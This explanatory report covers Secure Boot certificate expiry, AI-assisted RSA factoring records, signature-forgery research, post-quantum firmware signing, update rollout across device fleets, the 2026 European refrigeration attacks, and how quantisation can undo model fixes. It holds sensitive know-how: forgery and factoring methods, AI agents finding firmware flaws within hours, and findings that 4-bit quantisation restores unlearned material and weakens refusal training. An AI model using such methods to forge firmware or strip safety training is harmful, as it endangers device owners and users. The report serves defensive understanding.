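Microsoft planned years ahead for its Secure Boot certificates to expire, and the expiry caused much less disruption. The certificates, issued in 2011, ran out on 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026, according to Notebookcheck, and the October one had signed the Windows bootloader. In January, Microsoft began sending out replacements, dated 2023, through Windows Update. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* quotes a Microsoft director who called this one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts in the Windows ecosystem.

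The replacement followed the usual procedure, in which old keys authorise new ones. Microsoft could use its existing enrolment key to add the 2023 certificates to the list of permitted software, but replacing the enrolment key itself required the Platform Key above it, which belongs to the hardware maker. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says most devices receive the certificates automatically, but some also need new firmware from their manufacturer. The affected versions include Windows 11 IoT Enterprise, an edition made for equipment such as kiosks and industrial machines.

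PCs without the new certificates still start but may lose later protection at start-up, according to Windows Forum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026), published on 31 October, and Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026), published a week earlier. Microsoft signs new boot software with the 2023 key, which these PCs don't recognise, so they can't receive fixes for the boot process or additions to the list of banned software. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026* notes that unsupported systems, including Windows 10 machines whose owners haven't paid for extended updates, get no new certificates.

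It isn't clear how many PCs missed the change. Angry customers told Google about the Chromecast failure within hours, but PC owners have little reason to notice this problem because a PC can stop accepting boot fixes without any obvious sign. Tittel (2026), in *Post Patch Tuesday Secure Boot Cleanup*, advised users to check the certificates as part of their monthly update routine, but few owners of payment terminals will do that.

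The next deadline is stricter. Certificates that PCs use to recognise Microsoft's update servers expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027*. Most supported versions of Windows need the July 2026 security update or a later one before then. A device that misses the deadline loses access to Windows Update, so it can't fetch the updates that contain the new certificates. An administrator can still download the update separately and install it, which is easy in an office but expensive for machines scattered across a country.

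### How factoring breaks a signing key

RSA, one of the most widely used signature systems, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. The maker picks primes $p$ and $q$ and publishes $N = pq$ with a small number $e$. The private number $d$ satisfies

$$e \cdot d \equiv 1 \pmod{(p-1)(q-1)}.$$

To sign a hash $h$, the maker computes $s = h^d \bmod N$, and a device accepts the signature if $s^e \bmod N = h$. With $p = 3$, $q = 11$ and $e = 3$, $N$ is 33 and $d$ is 7. The signature of $h = 4$ is $4^7 \bmod 33 = 16$, and the check gives $16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$. Anyone who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can compute $d$ and sign anything.

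Real values of $N$ have hundreds of digits. An attacker needs only the public key, which is in every device, and can do all the work on their own computers, so the maker's servers show no sign of a break-in. The forged signatures are indistinguishable from real ones.

For the best known method on ordinary computers, the number field sieve, the work grows roughly as

$$\exp\!\left(1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right).$$

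### The records of September 2026

From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits long. On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin, announced that he had factored an 862-bit one (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts the computation at about 4,900 days on one graphics chip, or roughly $400,000, and the time from first prompt to answer at three weeks. Stephen Weis of Anthropic reported in his own note, *RSA-896* (2026), that he had factored an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September.

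Both runs used the existing method. The AI agents did the engineering, such as adapting the software to graphics chips and managing the runs. This did not reduce the amount of work, but the same paper estimates that the agents shortened the calendar time by a factor of four to eight.

In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) reports Weis as saying that many organisations with fleets of data-centre graphics chips could now break 1024-bit keys. The formula supports this. It makes a 1024-bit key about 78 times as hard to break as the 862-bit number. At $400,000 for the 862-bit number, a 1024-bit key would cost about $31 million to break, close to the paper's own estimate of $30 million. That is far too much to spend on stealing one person's data, but a government might well pay it for a maker's private firmware key, which gives control of every device that trusts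 it.

A 2048-bit key is about 90 billion times as hard as the 862-bit number by the same formula, so these records don't threaten it.

### Google DeepMind's two results

*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to reduce the computation needed to attack 1024-bit RSA. The first forges a signature without factoring anything. *New Attack Against RSA* (Schneier, 2026) dates the idea to 2007, and researchers first carried it out on 1024-bit RSA in September 2026, using 1,380 processor core-years over five months.

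DeepMind's agents repeated the forgery in 3.2 days, using 391 core-years of computing. Antipov (2026) writes in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that factoring the same key on ordinary processors would take between 500,000 and a million core-years. The test used a software imitation of a signing device, not a working system.

The attacker needs access to a service that signs data of their choosing, and has to make about 4 billion requests before picking what to forge. Someone with temporary access could therefore forge a release after losing that access. The requests would take 46 days at 1,000 a second, and a maker that signs a few releases a month should notice them. Schneier pointed out that the September attack works only on signatures without padding, the fixed formatting that normal RSA signatures add to the hash. Antipov reports that DeepMind's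 version can also work on one common padded format if the caller controls enough of the data. Makers can block it by having the signing device compute the hash itself.

The second result is a method for factoring many 1024-bit keys. An attacker would first do one large computation, about as much work as breaking a single key, and could then break each key with about a thirtieth of the usual work. Breaking 100 keys would take about as much work as breaking 4.3 keys otherwise would. DeepMind's researchers have calculated this saving but have not implemented the method. If it works, older products that have little in common except their use of 1024-bit keys become a more attractive target as a group.

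### Do devices in use still have such keys?

Some devices certainly still rely on 1024-bit keys, but there seems to be no public count. McPherrin (2026) notes in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* that the web gave up 1024-bit keys more than a decade ago. He used his desktop PC to factor a 512-bit key that Netscape had shipped in its 1999 browser. Netscape removed the key in 2002, and browsers are easy to replace. Antipov adds that the US standards agency, NIST, has long barred new signatures with 1024-bit keys but still allows systems to verify old ones, as a device with an old key in its fuses does.

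Embedded hardware changes more slowly. A message in the *1024 bit RSA* thread on the mailing list of CFRG, which advises the IETF on cryptography, describes a product still on sale whose hardware dates from around the late 1990s and can't handle keys above 512 bits. The writer altered the details to hide the company, so the account is only an anecdote. Makers rarely publish which key their boot code checks, so outside researchers have to open each model to find out. Phones and cars from the last ten years mostly use 2048-bit RSA or stronger systems. Old routers, cameras and industrial controllers may not, and they are also the devices least likely to get updates.

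### Signatures that quantum computers can't forge

A large quantum computer would break RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures that many newer devices use, at any practical key length. Nobody has built one yet, but makers have to consider the risk now because a chip they sell this year may still be checking signatures in 2041. Post-quantum signatures run on ordinary chips and rely on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. There are two main kinds for firmware.

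The security of hash-based signatures depends only on the hash function. In LMS, a scheme that NIST approved in 2020, the signer adds 2 checksum bytes to the 32-byte hash of the firmware and has a secret number for each of the 34 bytes. The public value for each byte is its secret number after 255 rounds of hashing. To sign a byte with the value 100, the signer reveals the secret number after 100 rounds, and the device hashes it another 155 times and checks that the result matches the public value. A forger could hash the revealed number once more to turn 100 into 101, but that would lower the checksum, and signing a lower checksum would require reversing the hash function.

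Each set of 34 secrets can sign only once. The signer therefore prepares many sets, 1,024 for example, and joins their public values in a hash tree whose top is the public key. That many sets would last 85 years at one release a month, but less than three years for a file signed daily, like The Update Framework's timestamp. If someone restores the signing server from a backup and it reuses a set, an attacker may be able to combine the two signatures into a forgery. SLH-DSA, a newer hash-based standard, does not require the signer to track used sets, but its signatures are much longer.

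ML-DSA, the other kind, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. It signs any number of times and needs no record. The standards define these sizes, in bytes:

| Scheme | Based on | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | Elliptic curves | 64 | 64 |
| RSA-2048 | Factoring | 256 | 256 |
| LMS, 1,024 signatures | Hash function | 56 | 1,452 |
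| ML-DSA-44 (smallest) | Lattices | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-87 (largest) | Lattices | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s (short version) | Hash function | 32 | 7,856 |

A few extra kilobytes are negligible for a phone or a camera with a 4-gigabyte system image. But a battery-powered sensor on a radio link of 1,000 bits a second needs about 19 seconds to receive the smallest ML-DSA signature, compared with half a second for an elliptic-curve one. Checking an LMS signature takes about 4,300 hashes on average, as much computing as hashing a 277-kilobyte file. ML-DSA needs less hashing but more working memory, often tens of kilobytes, which some microcontrollers don't have to spare. The public key takes up little fuse space in either case, because the fuses can store its 32-byte hash instead of the full key.

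### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published results about lattices found by one of its unreleased Claude models, including a new quantum attack on the structured lattices that ML-DSA uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, assessed the results the same day. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that at ML-DSA's present sizes, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far out of reach. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also concluded that the results don't break lattice cryptography.

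The long-term outlook has changed because the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly with key size than cryptographers had expected. Longer keys would therefore add less protection against quantum computers than they had assumed. The panel expects others to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether it will ever work against the key sizes in use. It advised continuing the move to post-quantum systems, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes based on different mathematics. On 3 December, NIST said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

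The results strengthen the case for hash-based signatures when the key is in fuses. If someone improves the attack, a maker can replace an ML-DSA key in ordinary storage but not one built into the boot code. Hash-based schemes have no lattice structure for such an attack to use, and a boot key signs so rarely that 1,024 signatures are plenty.

### Weaknesses that nobody has published

In the same week, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, and Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reported that Amazon, Apple and other large companies joined the call. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, saw no immediate threat to the public,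 and said NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, a distinction Britain's cybersecurity agency also drew, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reported on 6 December that the companies still recommended migrating faster. Both plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule. They haven't said which algorithms are affected, so a camera maker can't tell whether the 2048-bit RSA or elliptic-curve key in its devices is affected. It would be sensible to assume that it might be, since the recommended remedy is to replace public-key systems of this type.

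Anthropic and OpenAI can change the software on their own servers, but a maker with a million cameras has to send each one an update that adds a post-quantum check, and sign it with the old key before anyone can break that key. The update can protect later steps, such as the bootloader's check on the operating system and the check on each new release or model file, but it can't add an algorithm to the read-only program that starts the chip. After the update, someone who breaks the old key can't use it to send a forged release over the network. They can still install their own bootloader on any camera whose storage they can write to, for as long as the camera is in use.

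## Getting a fix onto every device

A maker that has replaced a leaked key or corrected a faulty detector still has to get the new software onto every device in its fleet. Some devices install it overnight, some take months, and some never do. The delay matters more once the fix is public, because anyone can compare the old software with the new and see what the maker repaired.

### Where devices drop out

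To install an update, a device must be switched on and connected, and must have room for the download. A phone switched off in a drawer can't get the update, and neither can a camera on a factory network with no internet access. Storage is a bigger obstacle for models than for ordinary fixes. A phone full of photographs may have space for a small security patch but not for a second copy of a 2.58-gigabyte language model. Even after the download, the update may not take effect for weeks if the owner keeps postponing the restart.

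A second-hand device can usually still update itself, but if a fix requires the owner to do something, the maker's email goes to the first buyer.

Other companies may also have to approve the update. On many Android phones, the phone maker first adapts Google's fix to each of its models, and a mobile carrier may then test it on its network. Businesses add their own checks. In *The Pain in the Cold Chain*, Logan (2026) explains that operators of shop refrigeration are slow to update because they can't casually restart the system that keeps food cold, they have hundreds of scattered sites, and many have no current list of which firmware runs where. Some of their equipment is past support, so there is no update to install.

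These losses multiply. Suppose 90% of a million cameras are still in support, 95% of those connect during the month, 97% of those have enough space, operators approve the update for 90% of the remainder, and 99% of the installations work:

$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.97 \times 0.90 \times 0.99 \approx 0.74$$

About 260,000 cameras keep the flaw, although no step stopped more than one camera in ten. The maker needs to know which step stopped each camera, because a camera with a full disk needs a smaller download and an unsupported camera has to be replaced.

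### How quickly fleets update

Apple reported in June 2025 that 82% of active iPhones had iOS 18, released in September 2024. Google reported in April 2025 that 4.7% of Android devices had Android 15, released the same autumn. This comparison exaggerates the gap in security, because Android phones can receive security fixes without moving to a new version. But it does show how slowly a change can spread when it has to pass through many companies. Google's own Pixel phones also run Android, and in 2017 most Pixel owners had the latest security update within a month.

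Updating an AI app doesn't necessarily update its model. In *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, Li, Dang and colleagues found that 56,682 of the 7,259,232 mobile apps in an archive, or about 0.8%, used AI. They treat three questions separately: how often the apps are updated, how app updates relate to model updates, and how app updates relate to framework updates. An app might get a new version every fortnight and still contain the model it launched with, so a developer can't rely on the app store's figures for the latest version to tell whether a corrected model has reached users.

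Makers of cameras and shop equipment rarely publish update rates. Logan cites figures from AttackClock, a site that combines public security data. They show a median of about five days between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in attacks, and an average of roughly 137 days to patch a critical flaw. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because a few very slow organisations can raise an average but not a median. The data also comes largely from office computers, which are easier to restart than a shop freezer. The figures are good evidence that attackers are often quicker than the people who install patches, but weak evidence of how much quicker they are for any particular device.

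### Releasing an update in stages

An update can also do damage, so large makers usually send it to a small share of the fleet first, watch for faults, and then widen the release. This is a staged rollout. If a fault hits each device independently with probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in a stage of $n$ devices is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a fault hits 1 device in 10,000, a rollout stage of 10,000 devices has about a 63% chance of including at least one case, so more than a third of such stages would miss the fault. A stage of 50,000 devices raises the chance to about 99%. For a 95% chance, a stage needs about $3/p$ devices, where $p$ is the fraction of devices affected, which is 30,000 devices here.

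A fault that appears in the stage can still go unnoticed. If only one affected device in ten reports it, a stage of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of producing any report. A device that can't start will report nothing, so the maker has to count devices that have gone silent as well as reports.

Ordinary faults also make new ones harder to detect. If 1 camera in 1,000 crashes on any given day for unrelated reasons, a stage of 50,000 has about 50 crashes a day, give or take 7, and the bad update adds 5. For the extra crashes to exceed three times the normal variation, the stage would need about 900,000 cameras, almost the whole fleet. The maker can detect the fault with far fewer cameras if each crash report includes the error that caused it, because a new type of error stands out after one or two cases.

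The formula also assumes that the devices in the stage resemble the rest of the fleet. Volunteers for early updates tend to have new devices, and a fault may affect only one old type of camera. Choosing devices at random from every type fixes that. Some faults take time to appear, however many devices are in the stage. A memory leak may take three weeks to crash a device, and a detector that fails in snow will pass every stage run in summer.

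### Two updates that did harm

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches for attacks from deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent Falcon a new data file, and the computers that loaded the file crashed and kept crashing whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that this happened to 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that couldn't start couldn't download the corrected one, so staff had to go from machine to machine and delete the file by hand.

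The file contained detection rules that used 21 input values, but the Falcon program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read memory beyond the end of its list, and an error that deep in the system crashes Windows. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st position, and the program that checked each new file also had a bug.

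Customers could hold back new versions of the Falcon program, but the data files went to everyone at once. The fault hit practically every machine that loaded the file, so a first stage of a few hundred machines would have exposed it within minutes. CrowdStrike has since started releasing the data files in stages too, let customers decide when to receive them, and made Falcon check the number of inputs.

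The lesson applies to AI models because a model file is also data that an installed program reads, and several companies now deliver models separately from the rest of the software. If they test model files less carefully than program code because weights "aren't code", they are repeating CrowdStrike's mistake.

In October 2025, an over-the-air update caused some Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids to lose drive power, in some cases on the road. The update was for the unit that handles the car's wireless connection, but it interfered with the computers that control the hybrid drive. Stellantis, which owns Jeep, withdrew it, sent out corrected software and recalled about 24,000 cars. Because of the recall, Stellantis had to report to the US regulator how many cars had received the fix, which it would not have had to do for an ordinary update.

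This failure affected fewer machines than CrowdStrike's, but each fault could have killed someone. The fault was also harder to catch automatically because the cars started and drove normally before they lost power. Android checks that new software starts correctly before it gives up the old copy, but a check like that would have missed this fault. A carmaker has to test how each unit's update affects the other units, and should block installation while the car is moving.

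### When waiting does more harm

Releasing an update in stages limits how many devices a bad update reaches, but it leaves devices open to attackers for longer. Suppose a security fix reaches 1% of a million cameras on the first day, 5% after two days, 25% after four and all of them after six. The cameras would spend about 5.38 million camera-days without the fix.

Suppose also that 1 update in 1,000 disables every camera that installs it, and that the first stage always reveals the fault. Sending every update to the whole fleet at once would disable an average of 1,000 cameras per update, while staging would disable 10, saving 990. Staging is worthwhile as long as attackers take over fewer than about 1 in 5,400 unrepaired cameras a day, assuming a hijacked camera is no worse than a disabled one.

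For a flaw that nobody is exploiting yet, the rate is probably far below that, so a cautious rollout is better. For a flaw that criminals are exploiting automatically across the internet, the rate can be far above that, and the maker should shorten the stages to hours. It can also start with the devices that attackers can reach most easily. Keeping the security fix separate from new features helps in both cases, because a small change is easier to test and operators have less reason to refuse it.

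### The attack on supermarket refrigeration

On the night of 11 October 2026, someone switched refrigeration units in hundreds of French supermarkets into defrost mode over the internet. Although the equipment isn't known to contain any AI models, it closely resembles a fleet of roadside cameras, since both consist of small computers that are spread over many sites and run for years without anyone maintaining their software.

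A cyberattack disrupted refrigeration at about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores in France, according to early counts (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*). Four days later, *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026) put the total at roughly 700. Shops threw away fresh and frozen food, and the Paris prosecutor opened an investigation (Euronews, 2026, *Hundreds of French supermarkets hit by cyberattack*). Near Bordeaux, the attackers reportedly changed freezer settings from −22°C to 150°C, and a technician saw several settings change every second, which suggests a program was doing it (Poireault, 2026, *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*).

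CERT-FR, the emergency response team of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, responded the next day with the alert *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026). CERT-FR confirmed that attackers had compromised many controllers from two Danfoss product lines, and later extended the alert to equipment from Copeland and its Dixell brand. It told operators to disconnect the controllers or restrict access to them. If operators suspected a break-in, they were to reset the controller to its factory state, install every available patch, and change the passwords and keys.

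By the time of the attack, a fix for at least some Danfoss controllers had existed for 14 months. Claroty, an industrial security company, found three flaws in the AK-SM 800A, and Danfoss repaired them in firmware released in August 2025, according to Cooling Post. Claroty published its detailed technical analysis a year later, two months before the attack. It had also counted more than 2,700 of the controllers that anyone could reach over the internet.

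Martin notes that nobody knows whether the attackers used those three flaws. But the evidence that missing updates were to blame is fairly strong. French television reported that the attackers went after older versions of the software. Danfoss told the Danish news agency Ritzau that most of the affected systems were older products (B.T., *Danfoss-systemer ramt i cyberangreb på franske supermarkeder*, 2026). Sekoia investigated the attack, and its report *The Cold Chain on Fire* describes the controllers as unpatched.

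Staging had little to do with the delay, since a six-day rollout would have taken less than 2% of those 14 months. One likelier cause is that the new firmware changes how the controller works. Danfoss warns customers that the unit restarts with strict security settings after they install version 4, and advises them to check first whether other companies' software connects to it. A shop manager may well put off an update that could cut off the temperature monitoring.

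Operators moved much faster when they only had to disconnect devices. Within days of the attack, the number of Danfoss controllers in France exposed to the internet had fallen by 71% (Poireault (2026), in *France*). This reduced the risk but did not fix any flaws. It also had drawbacks, because European food rules require shops to keep timed temperature records and alarms, and engineers use the same connection to fix faults remotely.

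Shops outside France had three weeks' warning before a second wave hit about a dozen European countries, including Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden, on the night of 1 November. Sekoia reports that someone reprogrammed cold rooms at three French blood service sites to reach 110°C the same night, and that staff then stepped in. *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (Zorz, 2026) quotes a Belgian installer who said most of his customers had moved to a secure connection after the French attack, and that a thorough repair needs physical changes to the refrigeration units as well as new software. The Swedish chain Ica said the attack reached only a few stores, whose connections ran outside its central network.

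Those who had done everything right then needed another fix. On 2 December, Danfoss was working on one for a different flaw in the same supported series. The flaw could let an attacker run their own code on the controller (gHale (2026), in *Danfoss Working on Refrigeration System Fix*).

### Hours to find a flaw

In his account of the attack, Logan describes a test of how quickly AI can find such flaws. His company, Finite State, gave AI agents only the compiled AK-SM 800A firmware from before the 2025 fix, without the published descriptions of its flaws. Within hours, the agents found two of the three flaws, the one that lets a stranger in and the one that lets the stranger run commands. A human engineer set up the run and reviewed the results.

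The engineers confirmed the second flaw in a laboratory but the first only by analysis, and they didn't carry out a complete attack. The agents missed the third flaw, which Finite State had not tuned them to look for. Finite State sells firmware analysis, so it benefits from the conclusion. It also chose firmware it knew was vulnerable, so the test doesn't show how often agents would search for days and find nothing. Logan doesn't claim that AI played a part in the French attack.

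Even with those reservations, the experiment changes the advice to makers. Many devices have been safe partly because reading compiled firmware took rare skill and weeks of work, and few attackers would bother for a fridge controller or a cheap camera. When it takes hours, obscurity protects such products much less. Makers can run the same tools on their own firmware before release, but the tools speed up only the search for flaws. An operator still has to wait as long as before for a quiet night to restart the freezers.

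### After support ends

In April 2026 Danfoss circulated a notice marked for internal use, *Integración de nuevos productos con el sistema AK-SM 800 ya existente* (2026), to prepare its staff for questions from customers with old equipment. Four older controllers, including the AK-SM 800 that preceded the 800A, had reached the end of their life and would get no more software updates or security improvements. Many were still running in shops.

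Danfoss says in the notice that cybersecurity rules don't allow it to release updates for these products, because any update would oblige it to bring them up to current standards, which isn't technically feasible. Six months earlier, Danfoss' *Tech Insider October 2025 edition* (2025) had announced that the company would keep phasing out products it could no longer update to meet new rules. If Danfoss is right, laws meant to make devices safer have stopped the repair of devices still in use.

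The argument looks weak, at least under the EU's main law, the Cyber Resilience Act. Its full requirements will apply to a product sold before December 2027 only if the maker substantially modifies it afterwards, and according to the Act's preamble, a security update that leaves the product's purpose unchanged normally doesn't count as such a modification. The notice doesn't name the rules Danfoss has in mind, and others may be stricter. Cost is probably part of the explanation, since each old platform needs its own engineers and test equipment. Danfoss still provides files, without a guarantee, that let some of its new devices work with the old AK-SM 800.

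A maker that ends support for a device can at least tell owners to disconnect it and offer them a discount on a replacement. It could also give another company what it needs to maintain the software, though this is difficult if the device accepts only updates signed by the maker.

### What the law requires

The UK's product security law, in force since April 2024, is the simplest of the three main ones. It covers connected products sold to consumers, such as cameras, televisions and smart speakers. Makers may not use a universal default password, and they must publish how to report a security flaw and the minimum period for which the product will get security updates. The law sets no minimum length, so a maker could comply by promising three months. Publishing the period still helps buyers. In the United States, which has no such general duty, staff of the Federal Trade Commission looked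 up 184 connected products in 2024 and couldn't find a support period for 163 of them.

The Cyber Resilience Act goes much further and covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, including industrial equipment such as refrigeration controllers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. The rule applies to old products as well as new ones and took effect exactly a month before the French attack. Logan thinks such an incident may trigger the duty to report, but doesn't say whether any manufacturer complied. Reporting warns other countries sooner but doesn't oblige anyone to install a patch.

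The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Makers must then support a product for as long as they expect people to use it, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. During that time they must fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide security updates free of charge, separately from new features where that is technically possible. Each update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later. Where it suits the product, updates should install automatically by default, but users must be able to postpone or refuse them, as the operator of a refrigeration controller might need to.

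A support period based on expected use should force makers of 15-year equipment to plan for more than the minimum. Much depends on how strictly regulators check makers' estimates, because a maker can save money by estimating that its cameras will last only five years. The Act also doesn't require operators to install updates. It mainly removes one of the obstacles described at the start of this section, the lack of an available update.

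Cars fall outside the Act because they have their own rules. UN Regulation 156 has applied to new types of vehicle in the EU since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A carmaker must have an approved process for managing updates. It must record which software each vehicle has, protect updates from tampering, and check whether a change affects anything the authorities approved, such as the brakes or steering. If it does, the carmaker may need a new approval before sending the update. If an update fails, the car must return to the earlier version or a safe state. The driver must also be told what an update will change. The regulation sets no minimum support period, so a carmaker can comply and still stop sending updates after a few years. It doesn't apply in the United States, where most of the faulty Jeeps were.

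None of the three laws sets a standard for how well a model must work. The Cyber Resilience Act covers weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, which could reasonably include an image filter's failure to catch a picture made to get past it. The Act does not require a manufacturer to correct a detector that misses cyclists at dusk, because no attacker is involved. Regulation 156 comes closest, because a new driving model may change a function that the authorities approved, in which case the carmaker needs their agreement first. But the regulation governs how the carmaker manages the change and does not provide a test of whether the new model drives better than the old one.

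## Whether a behavioural fix works once it is installed

A behavioural fix is an update meant to change what a model does, for example to stop a detector from missing cyclists at dusk. The maker can confirm that the update has arrived by having each device report its software version, but it is much harder to find out whether the device now behaves as intended. Compressing the model can undo the fix, and even if the fix survives compression, the model can still fail in situations slightly different from those the maker tested.

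### Five ways to change what a model does

The most thorough method is to retrain the model and send out new weights. This can correct almost any mistake, but the device may have to download the whole file again, and the new weights may make mistakes that the old ones didn't.

An adapter is much smaller. Suppose one layer of a language model has a grid $W$ of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, about 4.2 million in all. The adapter leaves them alone and adds two thin grids, $A$ with 16 rows and $B$ with 16 columns. For an input $x$, the engine computes

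$$y = Wx + B(Ax).$$

The two thin grids hold 65,536 numbers, 1/64 as many as $W$. If every layer of a model with 3 billion weights had an adapter of this shape, the download would be about 47 million numbers, or 94 megabytes at 16 bits each. The small size also limits what the adapter can change, so it suits a change to one task better than a broad correction.

A maker can also leave the model alone and change what the product does with its answers. If an image filter warns only about pictures that score above 0.5, lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches an explicit picture that scored 0.45 but still misses one that scored 0.02. It also adds a false warning for every harmless picture that scores between 0.4 and 0.5. If 1 in 1,000 harmless pictures falls in that range and the fleet checks 100 million harmless pictures a day, users get 100,000 more false warnings daily.

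Language models usually receive written instructions from the app before the user's text. A maker can change these instructions in minutes, but the model doesn't always follow them. The last option is to turn the feature off remotely, which stops the harm on every device that receives the command but repairs nothing.

The sizes below are for a language model on a phone. A complete set of weights for a small object detector may take up only a few megabytes.

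| Change | Download | Usual speed | What it can repair | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | 0.75 to 2.6 GB | Weeks, including retraining and tests | Almost any mistake | Reinstall the old weights, if someone kept them |
| Adapter | About 100 MB | Days to weeks | One task or style of answer | Delete it |
| Threshold | Under 1 KB | Hours to days | Mistakes close to the threshold | Restore the old value |
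| Instructions | A few KB | Hours to days | Tone, format, topics to avoid | Restore the old text |
| Remote switch-off | Under 1 KB | Minutes to hours, if the device is online | Nothing, but it stops the harm | Switch the feature on again |

Makers often combine a quick change with a slower one. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and slowed down but didn't stop. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles (US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). More than two weeks after the incident, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

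### Fixes that disappear in rounding

Retraining often moves each weight only a little, and quantisation can then round the change away. With the step of 0.02 used earlier, a weight of 0.513 is stored as 26. If a fix moves the weight to 0.518, dividing by the step gives 25.9, which also rounds to 26, so the device receives the same number as before. The weight would have to rise to 0.53 to change the stored number.

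If the weights are spread evenly between rounding steps, the chance that a shift of size $\delta$ changes a weight's stored value is $\delta / s$, where $s$ is the step size. In an 8-bit file with a step of 0.02, a shift of 0.005 changes 25% of the stored values. A 4-bit file covering the same range needs a step of about 0.32, so the same shift changes only about 1.6% of them. Each of those values moves by a full step, 64 times the intended shift, so the part of the fix that remains has large errors.

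Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, measured how quantisation affects unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular material, such as private data, without retraining it from scratch. They applied six unlearning methods to language models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With the methods designed to protect the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and this rose to 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

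In one test on the novels, the researchers gave the model the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the book. The original model scored 99.8. One unlearning method brought the score down to 13.0, and it was still 12.4 after 8-bit quantisation, but 4-bit quantisation raised it to 75.6. A comparison model trained without the novels scored 13.6 at 4 bits, so the higher score meant that the knowledge had come back. Unlearning had barely moved the weights, and 4-bit rounding returned most of them to their old values.

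Unlearning methods deliberately make only small changes to the weights, because the steps used in normal training, about 30 times as large, would damage the rest of the model. Quantisation methods that use sample text to choose their scales more carefully recovered just as much of the forgotten material as simpler ones.

Zhang and colleagues tried larger steps, restricted to the parts of the model most closely linked to the unwanted text. With the method described above, this cut the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score for related knowledge the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. With another method, the score on a test of truthful answers fell from 35.1 to 0.2 even before quantisation. The researchers call their remedy unstable because it depends heavily on its settings.

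These results come from research models and one type of fix, so the 83% figure doesn't predict how much of a phone maker's correction would survive. The researchers also didn't test 2-bit models, which Apple uses on phones. Apple imitates the rounding during training, and a fix trained the same way should be more likely to survive. An adapter avoids much of the problem because the engine can store it at higher precision and add it while the model runs. This advantage is lost if the maker merges the adapter into the weights before quantising them.

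### Safety training after compression

Compression can also weaken a language model's training to refuse harmful requests. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) reviews studies in which quantised models lost some of their safety training while still scoring well on a standard measure of language quality. Some weaknesses appeared only in the 4-bit copy. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) points out that random noise in the weights or a hardware fault may also weaken a model's safety behaviour, even without an attacker.

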